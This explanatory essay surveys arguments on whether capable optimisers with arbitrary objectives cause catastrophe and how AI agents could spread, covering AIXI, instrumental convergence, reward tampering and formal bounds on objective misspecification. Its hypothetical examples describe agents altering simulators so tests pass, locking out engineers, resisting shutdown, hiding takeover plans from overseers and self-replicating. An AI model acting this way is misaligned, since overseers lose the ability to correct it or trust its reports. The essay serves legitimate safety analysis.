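# Would an optimiser with an arbitrary goal cause catastrophe, and how fast could such AI spread?

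## What the two questions ask and the terms they need

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about what a very capable optimiser would do if its objective had little to do with human preferences. Some argue that almost any such objective would lead it to cause a catastrophe or let one happen. Researchers also disagree about how fast capable AI systems could multiply if computing power became plentiful and the methods for building them became public, and whether anyone could contain the spread.

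For both questions, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Even a very costly cyberattack might not meet that definition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI programs might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a lasting network of hijacked computers under common control. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he had in mind losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Losses of that size would be an economic disaster, but not a catastrophe unless many people also died or humans permanently lost control.

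"Loss of control" also needs a careful definition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public sources, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". It technically covers everything from a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails to a superintelligent system that resists shutdown while it gathers resources across the world, but only cases at the extreme end of that range are catastrophes.

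### A route planner and its objective

The navigation software in a car is a small optimiser. The driver enters a destination, and the software compares possible routes and picks the one with the lowest estimated driving time. Driving time is its objective, the number by which it ranks the routes. The driver also wants a safe and tolerable journey that doesn't cut past a primary school at half past three. Nobody has written all of that down, so driving time serves as a proxy objective, a goal that a system is given or trained on and that only approximates what its designers want. The fastest route is usually one the driver would be happy with, but sometimes it is a farm track. Software that searches more thoroughly will find more of these unsuitable routes.

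*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) adds that whether something is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, not just on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because it does not search among options as its designer did. Similarly, a training process has optimised most image-recognition networks, but they do not in general optimise anything themselves. A neural network could, however, contain a procedure that predicts the results of several plans and selects the best, which would make it an optimiser. Arguments about optimisers apply to present AI models only to the extent that the models work this way.

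A universal optimiser generalises the navigation software, replacing the road map with any environment the system could learn about and driving time with any objective. It is an idealisation, and no real computer could run its standard mathematical example, AIXI, in full. Such a system would pursue an arbitrary objective as readily as a sensible one. An arbitrary objective is a goal chosen without regard to human preferences, so it carries little or no information about them. Examples are the number of left turns on the journey and the sum of the digits on every number plate the car passes.

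Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the idea precise by calling an objective "uninformed" if it shares zero bits of information with what the designer really wants and with the facts of the environment. Their example is a scoring rule computed by a neural network with random, untrained settings. A robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. They contrast it with a superintelligent robot, meaning one more capable than humans across virtually all domains, that maximises the random score computed from its camera images. This second robot would use all its ability to produce whatever scenes score highest, and those need not resemble the present world. On this account, the danger comes from pursuing an unrelated goal competently, and a lack of competence protects against it.

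A proxy objective falls between the random score and a complete statement of what people want. It contains some information about human preferences, and much of the theoretical dispute is about how much would be enough.

Even if a designer chooses the training goal with care, the trained system may pursue a different one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. Throughout training, the goals "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system may then head competently for the red objects.

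### Aiming at harm, causing it and permitting it

An optimiser could be involved in a catastrophe in different ways, as a power grid example shows. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent (an AI system that writes and operates software) that maintains the code for a utility company's grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and success in periodic simulation tests. Most outages occur because sensor readings cross a safety threshold and trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The plan doesn't require a blackout, so the agent would cause one as a side effect. An objective that only counts outages might record the destruction of the whole grid as a single outage.

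Suppose next that an engineer notices the loosened thresholds and prepares to restore them, which would push the count up again. If the agent searches widely enough, it could find the option of locking the engineers out. If it takes that option, it aims at a harmful state, human loss of control over the grid, as a means to its goal, even though its objective contains no term for engineers. Theorists expect this pattern across very different goals and call this claim instrumental convergence.

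"Aims" means that the search selected a plan because the harmful step raises the score, and it implies no malice. The distinction matters because Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that describing agents as "going rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues.

Permitting harm is different again, because someone else does the damage and the agent lets it happen. Suppose the agent runs its own grid flawlessly and finds signs that an attacker is about to bring down a neighbouring region's grid. The agent sends no warning, because a warning would use a little computing time and prevent no outage that counts towards its objective.

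That last case may not be the optimiser's doing. Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against a baseline, the value that people already get without the agent's help. They count an outcome as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set no higher than that baseline, which is a more abstract test than mass death. An agent that does nothing passes this test because it leaves the utility where it was. But the baseline assumes that people are still watching for attacks. If the utility has dismissed the staff who did this, inaction by the agent can be ruinous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this kind of handover passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because competitors do, or because they trust the systems strongly. In active loss of control, systems circumvent or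 oppose human oversight, as when the grid agent locks out the engineers.

These harms also need different remedies. Designers can usually patch an objective once they have seen a side effect, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all side effects beforehand. When the harm is a means to the goal, a patch would threaten the agent's plan, so a capable enough agent has a reason to prevent it. Watching for these two kinds of harm helps little against permitted harm, which requires people to keep doing the protective work themselves or an objective that gives weight to protection.

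### Weights, running and agents

The second question depends on what would spread. A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers called model weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training searches for these weights, using a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts them so that the model scores better on its training objective. Running the model means using the finished weights to compute an output from an input. A developer pays for training once, and the price is enormous for the most advanced models. Running the model costs far less per use, but every running copy needs its own computing power.

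This asymmetry matters because whoever holds the weights can skip the training, though they still need machines to run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that models do markedly better on complex reasoning tasks when they use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering, so a copy on a weak computer may perform worse than the same weights in a data centre. Smaller models can run on surprisingly modest hardware. In an Anthropic study that UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) summarises, researchers split one model's weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each and ran it on them. The researchers set up the boxes themselves; the model did not break into them.

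A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and a model that only answers questions has limited ability to affect the world. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on its own, according to a Scientific American report on agents that took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a 2026 test. The model proposes an action, such as a command to a computer. Other software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next action.

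### Three routes to an outbreak

An outbreak is a rapid rise in the number of capable, self-directed AI agents that no single institution can switch off. The last condition matters most, because ten thousand agents on scattered machines in forty countries might be an outbreak, while a million on one company's servers are not if the company can switch them all off. An outbreak could happen by three routes, alone or in combination.

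Many people may build such systems independently. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) gives four conditions under which this becomes likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work. Unsafe AGI must be considerably easier to build than safe AGI, know-how must limit progress more than computing power does, the computing power available to individuals must grow quickly, and organisations must be bad at keeping their software secret. Bergal presents this as an intuition based on machine learning at the time, when small teams reproduced the leaders' results with far fewer resources, and she leaves open whether it is a distinct class of danger. *ai and cheap weapons* reaches a similar conclusion from cost alone. It argues that even without leaks, more efficient algorithms keep making dangerous models cheaper to train,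 much as cheap computing turned cryptography from a government-controlled technology into a common one.

People may also copy or release a system that already exists. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. It loses that control if someone steals the weights or if it publishes them, which makes the system an open-weight model that anyone may download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats release as irreversible and notes that users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models relatively easily. Diffusion means spread through people, whether they build a system independently or copy an existing one.

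An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. According to UA.News, Anthropic's researchers divide this process into finding a target, getting access to it, configuring the model to run there, and spreading onward from the new machine. After breaking in, the agent must still get the model running on unfamiliar hardware. If every step works, shutting down one infected computer no longer stops the agent, a worry that researchers raised with Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. An agent might also start the process by sending its own weights out of its developer's servers, which AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* calls self-exfiltration.

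A useful measure for this route is the reproduction number from epidemiology, which here means the average number of new copies that each running copy produces before someone removes it. If the number is 1.5, a single copy leads to about 58 copies in the tenth generation. If it is 0.9, the expected number is about a third of a copy, and the copies are dying out. The speed of spread also depends on how long each generation lasts. With a reproduction number of 2, the tenth generation has 1,024 copies, and reaching it takes ten days if each generation lasts a day and most of a year if each lasts a month.

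The literature has no standard name for this scenario, and "outbreak" is not an established term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "proliferation" for the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists, a word familiar from nuclear weapons that puts people at the centre. Bergal's "vulnerable world" describes the condition of society rather than the agents in it. "Rogue AI" is common in the press but covers events that differ greatly in seriousness. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) tries to separate them. Sourbut writes that agents have already broken into systems and out of their test environments, while full escape and the infiltration of organisations from within remain hypothetical, though perhaps near. By that account, no outbreak had happened by October 2026.

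### How the questions join

The question about objectives concerns how dangerous one system would be, while the question about spread concerns how many there would be and whether anyone could stop them. Either danger could exist without the other. A sufficiently capable optimiser might do irreversible harm before it was ever copied. And if agents with no dangerous goals of their own spread widely, criminals or hostile states could still use them, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

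Together, though, they change what it takes to be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently built system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With a hundred such systems, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Copying a single system does not raise the risk in the same way, because copies of the same weights will probably share the same faults. If the original is harmless, the copies are likely to be harmless too, at least until someone retrains them. But if the original is dangerous, switching it off achieves little, because its copies can keep running.

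For this reason, a careful leading developer may not be enough. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio points out that even if researchers knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is unclear how they would prevent others from building the dangerous kind. Bergal worries that even if a safe system came first and could help with defence, its advantage would be too small to protect against unsafe ones built soon afterwards.

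## Why an agent with almost any goal might cause or allow a catastrophe

Nobody has built a superintelligent optimiser, so the case that an arbitrary objective is dangerous rests mainly on theory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised universal optimiser, gives that theory an exact starting point.

### The AIXI rule

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It does not know what kind of world it is in. It therefore considers every computer program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took. Each of these programs is a hypothesis about the world. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan, which this formula defines:

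best plan = arg max over π of Σ 2^(−L(q)) × V(π, q)

Here π is a plan, meaning a rule that specifies an action for everything the agent might observe. Each q is one of the programs, and L(q) is its length in bits. V(π, q) is the total reward the plan would collect from now to the end of the agent's planning horizon if q were the true world. The sum Σ runs over all the programs that fit the past, and "arg max" selects the plan with the largest sum. In words, AIXI weights every computable hypothesis about the world by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

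Each extra bit of length halves the weight AIXI gives a program. Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one then counts eight times as much. Plan A would collect a reward of 6 in the world the shorter program describes and nothing in the world the longer one describes. Plan B would collect 5 in the first world and 20 in the second. Plan A scores 8 × 6 = 48 and plan B scores 8 × 5 + 20 = 60, so AIXI follows plan B.

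In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible under a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They note that AIXI, like any agent that reasons by perfect probability theory, knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

The rule does not refer to human welfare. People appear only inside the programs, as part of a world that generates observations. A program detailed enough to describe the Earth would include its eight billion people, and AIXI could predict their suffering very accurately. But the prediction would affect AIXI's choice only if the suffering changed its reward. Designers who want AIXI to protect people must therefore make the reward fall whenever people come to harm, and must prevent AIXI from breaking that link to get a higher reward.

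In one small world in the software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent moves around a grid collecting rewards. One square lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number the software can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. Ordinary play earns far less, so a reward maximiser does best by going to that square. Researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other ways of exploiting a badly designed reward, because the agent interferes with the measurement itself. The design therefore has to keep the agent from ever controlling its reward signal, since describing the task more carefully would not prevent this interference.

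An agent that sat on that square forever would be useless but harmless. The argument for catastrophe is incomplete without a reason why the agent would compete with people instead.

### Common means to different ends

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

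*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the argument in a form that is easier to check. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People feel no urge to file their tax returns, for example, but they file them because not filing would cause trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Bostrom starts from the premise that intelligence does not determine goals, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. Even if a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths, he argues, it might not act on them, because it could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty turns moral truth into motivation. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his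 future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants. The thesis is only about what is possible, and it leaves open which goals developers will produce. Bostrom thinks, though, that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human values.

The argument also assumes that the goal extends into the future. A chess robot wins no more games once someone switches it off, so plans that keep it running score higher, even if it places no value on its own survival. Plans that stop engineers from retraining it to play draughts score higher for the same reason.

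More controversially, Bostrom claims that extra resources help with almost any goal, even modest-sounding ones. Imagine an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected success will continue as long as checking has some value and nothing else has more. Similarly, an agent that cares only about one planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. Bostrom accepts that this premise fails when resources take more effort to acquire than they are worth, which may be true for agents without advanced technology.

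None of this hurts people unless the agent needs what they need or they can interfere with it. Bostrom argues that humans might threaten such an agent and are certainly made of matter it could use. The argument depends heavily on this step, because a robot that takes a little more electricity than it should is only a nuisance. The essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* therefore locates the danger in aims that are both unintended and ambitious. In 2012 Bostrom concluded that an agent with a goal like calculating pi would have reason "in many situations" to seek unlimited resources and remove threats. By 2014 he was calling existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence, a claim that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes and sets out to test with decision theory. The 2014 claim is much stronger, and it depends on whether real systems face situations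 that favour seizing power.

Everitt and colleagues note that in some game-theoretic situations the usual instrumental goals can fail, because other agents respond to an agent's goals. Suppose the chess robot wants electricity now and offers to pay next month. A supplier who can inspect the robot's goals sees that it would gain by defaulting, and refuses. The robot may then do better by rewriting its goals so that it always honours contracts, even though an agent normally has reason to keep its goals unchanged. Bostrom describes the same exception and adds that an agent with rivals of similar power may find that they already hold the available resources. If the agent only suspects that such rivals exist, he writes, the strategic effects are not yet well understood. These exceptions require partners who can verify the agent's goals or rivals who can retaliate, and an agent far ahead of everyone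 else might face neither.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue informally, and Marklund and colleagues have since put a related claim into the form of a theorem.

### How uncertainty about reward could lead to control of it

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion about an agent that has to learn its goal from a signal. They rely on six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

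1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning something, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the rival hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. An experiment to find out which of these two hypotheses is right would cost little according to either of them.
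5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

Cohen calls an AI "sufficiently advanced" only if it is capable of taking over the world. He does not expect merely human-level AI to threaten human existence, except by helping to create something more capable.

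Cohen and Hutter explain the reasoning with a thought experiment in their Conversation article, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have all matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so an agent that is good at forming hypotheses will consider that either one could determine its reward. It can test which one does by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

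A rough calculation shows why the test would be worthwhile. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has a million steps left, and it gives the camera hypothesis only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Suppose also that the agent loses one full unit of reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can hold up a 1 from then on and gain 0.4 per step, or 400,000 in total. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected gain is 400 units, far more than the one unit lost. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain would be 0.04 and the test would not be worthwhile. This is one reason the argument may not apply to agents with short horizons, just as it may not apply to agents that only imitate people.

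The reward is whatever number the camera reads, so the agent is certain to receive the number on the paper and discard the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera reads.

Not every agent would be willing to experiment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. The agent might believe that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, or that it depends on which keys are pressed. An agent that averages over its hypotheses gains by trying to take over the keyboard to see what happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges a plan by the worst result among the hypotheses it takes seriously. It would not try to take over the keyboard, because doing so would score badly if reward depends on satisfaction.

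The assumption about bias can also be questioned, and Cohen grants that it may fail for some systems. For an agent that has seen only chessboards, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is very simple. The rival hypothesis has to describe the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that records the win, so in AIXI's terms it is a much longer program and gets far less weight. But Cohen expects most economically useful agents to work in the real world. These agents already need a detailed model of their surroundings, so including the device that delivers their reward adds comparatively little to the description.

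In this argument, human survival is at stake only after the agent controls the camera. Holding up a piece of paper takes hardly any energy, and the reward can't rise above 1, but the agent can still raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 at every future step. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy could always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera. The agent would then compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and it would win if the assumptions about possibility and winning hold. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an outcome in which no energy would remain for things like growing food. The agent would also have reason to remove people who might unplug the camera.

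This last stage requires that one more joule always benefits the agent on balance. An agent that could stop at 99.9 per cent certainty of success would leave most of the planet's energy alone. AIXI's rule has no such stopping point, because "arg max" always selects the highest-scoring action, even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives.

People would presumably try to switch the agent off long before this. Cohen replies that any workable plan for seizing control would have to stay hidden until people could no longer stop it, and that the agent could first set up helper programs to carry on without it. He doubts that having a person approve each action would help much, since a successful plan would need actions that look innocent. Both replies assume an agent that can already outwit its overseers, so they do not show that oversight fails against weaker systems.

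Everitt and co-authors, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describe changes to the training objective that remove the incentive itself in formal models. Cohen objects that their remedy for one kind of tampering, in which the agent alters the information that determines its reward, works only if the agent knows its environment from the start. Designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand, which they cannot do.

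### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a neural network trained with reward might not. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues this in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training with rewards, called reinforcement learning, adjusts the network after each reward to make whatever led to that reward more likely. The reward shapes the network, but the finished network need not represent reward or aim at it.

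Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza counts as one only if it reliably picks the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. An agent that learned to pursue pizza would have no reason to interfere with the reward counter. Turner limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building a separate model of the world for planning.

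In reply, Cohen concedes that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying to win at chess, without paying attention to reward. He then imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. It cannot know beforehand what counts as success, so on its first attempts it has to try things, see which bring reward and work out why. He argues that the agent must be able to seek reward deliberately to do well across many such games, and that an agent that has found this strategy effective would consider using it elsewhere.

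His critics answer that a human player starts with expectations about what success in a game looks like and then adjusts them. Cohen regards this as the same strategy described differently, since the player still treats the score as evidence of success and acts to raise it. The critics also point out that people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine, the brain chemical usually associated with reward. Cohen responds that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because many of their desires, such as sexual attraction, are innate. We can therefore infer little from human indifference to dopamine about a system whose goals come only from reward.

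The video game example shows that some tasks require an agent to work out where reward comes from, but not that the agent would carry this habit into every other setting, or that it would value the reward signal above everything it had learned to pursue through that signal. Cohen treats the wider habit as the natural result, but how a network generalises from its training is an empirical question. Turner's argument does not apply to agents that explicitly plan to maximise predicted reward, as AIXI does.

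Even if Turner is right about a particular system, that system is not necessarily safe. An agent that pursues pizza has a goal, and Bostrom's argument applies to it if that goal is ambitious and far-reaching enough. Cohen's more specific prediction, that the agent will seize control of its own reward, would no longer apply, though.

### Letting a disaster happen

An agent with an arbitrary objective could also allow a catastrophe it did nothing to start. Suppose an agent's score is the number of digits of pi it calculates. It detects a natural virus that will kill a billion people, and it could design a vaccine in time, but only by using three days of computing in which it would calculate no digits. The agent decides by comparing the digits it would lose in those three days with the digits it would lose if the pandemic ran its course.

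| Situation | Effect of the pandemic on output | Best option for the score | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human technicians maintain the data centre | 40 days lost | Design the vaccine, losing 3 days | Averted |
| Machines maintain the data centre | 1 day lost | Do nothing, losing 1 day | Permitted |
| Human technicians maintain it, but a stockpile of spare parts would replace their work at a cost of 2 days | 40 days lost without the stockpile | Build the stockpile, losing 2 days | Permitted |
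| Machines maintain it, and the pandemic frees electricity for computing | 5 days gained | Do nothing, gaining 5 days | Permitted |

The billion deaths are the same in every row and have no effect on the decision. The agent prevents the disaster only if the disaster would lower its score more than prevention would, and only if it can't protect itself in a way that lowers its score less. When the disaster is uncertain, the agent multiplies the loss by its probability. With a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic, the expected loss in the first situation is 0.05 × 40 = 2 days. The agent would lose more than that on the vaccine, so it would take the risk even though it depends on human technicians. In the last situation, it would turn down the vaccine even if it lost no days on it.

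If the designers made deaths reduce the score, the size of the penalty would decide which disasters were worth preventing.

### Needing people, or trading with them

An agent that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive. Computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, all of which people provide. If an agent couldn't replace that work, killing everyone would cause it to shut down too. Bostrom accepts that someone might set things up so that an agent best achieves its goal by promoting human welfare, but he objects that the agent would cooperate only while that arrangement lasted. For example, an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity, and its earlier good conduct would have given no warning.

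An agent that depends on human workers also has a reason to end that dependence. Suppose building machines to replace the workers would use up two years of the agent's output, and taking over the resources they use would then raise its yearly output by 1 per cent. The agent would recover the lost output after 200 years, so it would replace the workers if it planned 1,000 years ahead, while an agent that planned only 50 years ahead would keep them. Even before replacing them, the agent needs only the people who keep it running. Its need for people could still matter a great deal in practice, because having to build up its own industry first would give others time to notice.

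Another reply appeals to the gains from trade. Economists have long held that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each specialises in what it does relatively well. A superintelligent agent might therefore do better by leaving some work to people and paying them for it. But this principle compares trade with no trade and assumes that each side keeps what it owns, whereas the agent might be able to take what people own.

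Suppose people control 100 units of energy and, by trading, supply the agent with goods worth 30 to it after payment. If the agent seized the energy, it could produce goods worth 90. Trade is better for the agent than leaving people alone, but it is better than seizure only if the agent would lose more than 60 through fighting, damage and retaliation. People who could inflict such losses would be fairly safe, and so would people whose work was worth nearly as much to the agent as the energy they use. An agent far more efficient than people, and strong enough to defeat them with small losses, would gain more by taking the energy.

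A binding commitment could change this calculation. While people still had something the agent needed, they could insist that it make keeping agreements a final goal, the exception that Bostrom and Everitt and colleagues describe. The agent would then have a reason to keep its word even after breaking it became profitable. But people would need to be able to inspect the agent's goals and verify that the new one was real while they could still refuse the deal.

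## What the formal proofs about misspecified objectives show

The arguments for instrumental convergence leave open how accurately a designer would have to describe human preferences before a powerful optimiser became safe. In March 2026 Marklund and colleagues proved a lower limit on this, measured in bits. Other researchers have proved that an almost perfect objective can still lead to the worst possible outcome, and that under stricter conditions a small error in the objective does only a little damage. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about where the errors lie.

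### The designer, the agent and two rewards

In the March model, a designer gives an agent an objective before the agent learns how its environment works. An outcome is the whole record of what follows. For the coding agent that maintains a power grid, this would include every later request for code, sensor reading and test log. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent behaves, and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy.

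The true reward measures how much the designer values each outcome, with a maximum of 1. The proxy reward is the number the agent maximises, such as the grid agent's score for outages and simulation tests. Both depend on outcomes rather than on how the agent behaves, which is why Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist.

The agent is as capable as possible. It knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Its performance is the true reward that this policy earns on average, given everything the designer is unsure about, including the designer's own preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains that people could in principle write out their preferences as a program if they had enough time, but they don't know beforehand which program it would be.

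Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between two reference values. The first is the value of the best uninformed policy, which someone could choose without knowing anything particular about the true reward or the environment. On the grid, the agent might submit random text as code. The text would fail to run, so the old software would stay in place and the lights would stay on. The second is the value of optimising an uninformed reward function, as the superintelligent robot with the random score does. This value is probably very low. The examples that follow use invented values of 0.9 for the uninformed policy, about 0.01 for optimising an uninformed reward, and 0.5 for the threshold.

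The argument depends on a wide gap between the two values. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the world does well without an agent. Past work has improved it, people still look after it, and human preferences evolved to fit conditions on Earth, such as oxygen in the air. An agent that pushes the world towards an unrelated goal can undo all of this.

That paper also replaces the single threshold with a scale. The upper end is the value people get if nobody deploys the agent. The lower end, "orthogonal value", is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as one that draws each state of the world at random. If these ends are 0.9 and 0.01, a robot that knocks over a vase might reduce the value to 0.899, which is a trivial harm. A robot that reduces it to 0.1 has removed about 90 per cent of the difference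 between the two ends. The paper does not use the worst possible outcome as the lower end, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. It compares a misaligned agent to people who cut down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but a smaller one than deliberate torture would be.

### An illustration of the information needed

Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is acceptable and that the agent can bring about any outcome. If its objective contains no information about human preferences, it has a one in a hundred chance of reaching an acceptable outcome. Each yes-or-no answer about what people want provides up to one bit of information and can halve the number of possible outcomes, so the objective needs about 7 bits for the agent to reach an acceptable outcome reliably (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). If only one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is acceptable, it needs about 1,000 bits.

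A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message, so extreme rarity alone does not make a safe objective impractical to specify.

The requirement becomes much larger when the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, each outcome falls at random into one of many groups, and the agent can reach only one group. The designer has to write the objective before learning which group that is, so the objective has to identify an acceptable outcome in every group. With a thousand groups and one acceptable outcome in a hundred, a reliable objective needs about 6.6 bits for each group, or 6,600 bits in total.

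### The theorem and its conditions

The general theorem has the same form. If the agent's average performance is at least the safety threshold, then the proxy must satisfy

bits about preferences ≥ (1/p) × D(T, v)

where D(T, v) = T log₂(T/v) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − v))

Here T is the safety threshold, and v is the value of optimising an uninformed reward function plus half the standard deviation of the resulting true reward. For each outcome, an agent with full knowledge of the environment has some best chance of bringing it about. The average of that chance over the environments the designer considers possible is the outcome's attainability, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

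With T = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, which is lower than 6.6 because the agent now needs to succeed only about half the time. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) of information about preferences. With fewer bits, average performance falls below the threshold. More bits would not guarantee safety, because the designer could use them to describe preferences that don't affect what the agent does.

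So the conclusion that a safe objective is unattainable depends on the numbers put into the formula, and Marklund and colleagues choose very large ones for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable. The total would be millions or billions of terabytes.

The estimate of terabytes is open to question. Describing one exact future takes far more information than picking out any acceptable one, which took only 7 bits when one in a hundred futures was acceptable. The estimate makes sense only if acceptable records are extremely rare among all possible records. That could be true, since nearly every terabyte-long string of data is noise that looks nothing like the logs of a working utility. But it depends on an assumption about how to count outcomes that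 the theorem does not provide.

The proof also requires the true reward to be independent of the full range of outcomes that a capable agent could reach. The present world can still be good for people under this condition, because the condition restricts what is possible, not what happens by default. In practice, the true reward and the reachable outcomes are probably related. Roads, power stations and hospitals exist because people wanted what they provide, so good outcomes may be easier to reach than chance would suggest. It is hard to say how much this would matter for an agent that could rebuild all of them.

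A more doubtful condition is that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. If they were, an agent that knew people hate a 60-minute blackout could infer nothing about how they feel about a 61-minute one. Real preferences have far more structure, and machine learning works by finding such structure.

### Whether generalisation reduces the requirement

Marklund and colleagues answer this objection with a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. An agent that learns the true reward of one blackout therefore knows it for every blackout in that cluster. The lower limit has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the best cluster.

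They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the environment has no randomness and the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, so does the whole cluster, and the multiplier 1/p is still a million.

The requirement is very different if attainability varies within a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63 per cent, and the multiplier falls from a million to about 1.6. With the earlier values of T and v, the requirement drops from 2.3 million bits to less than 4.

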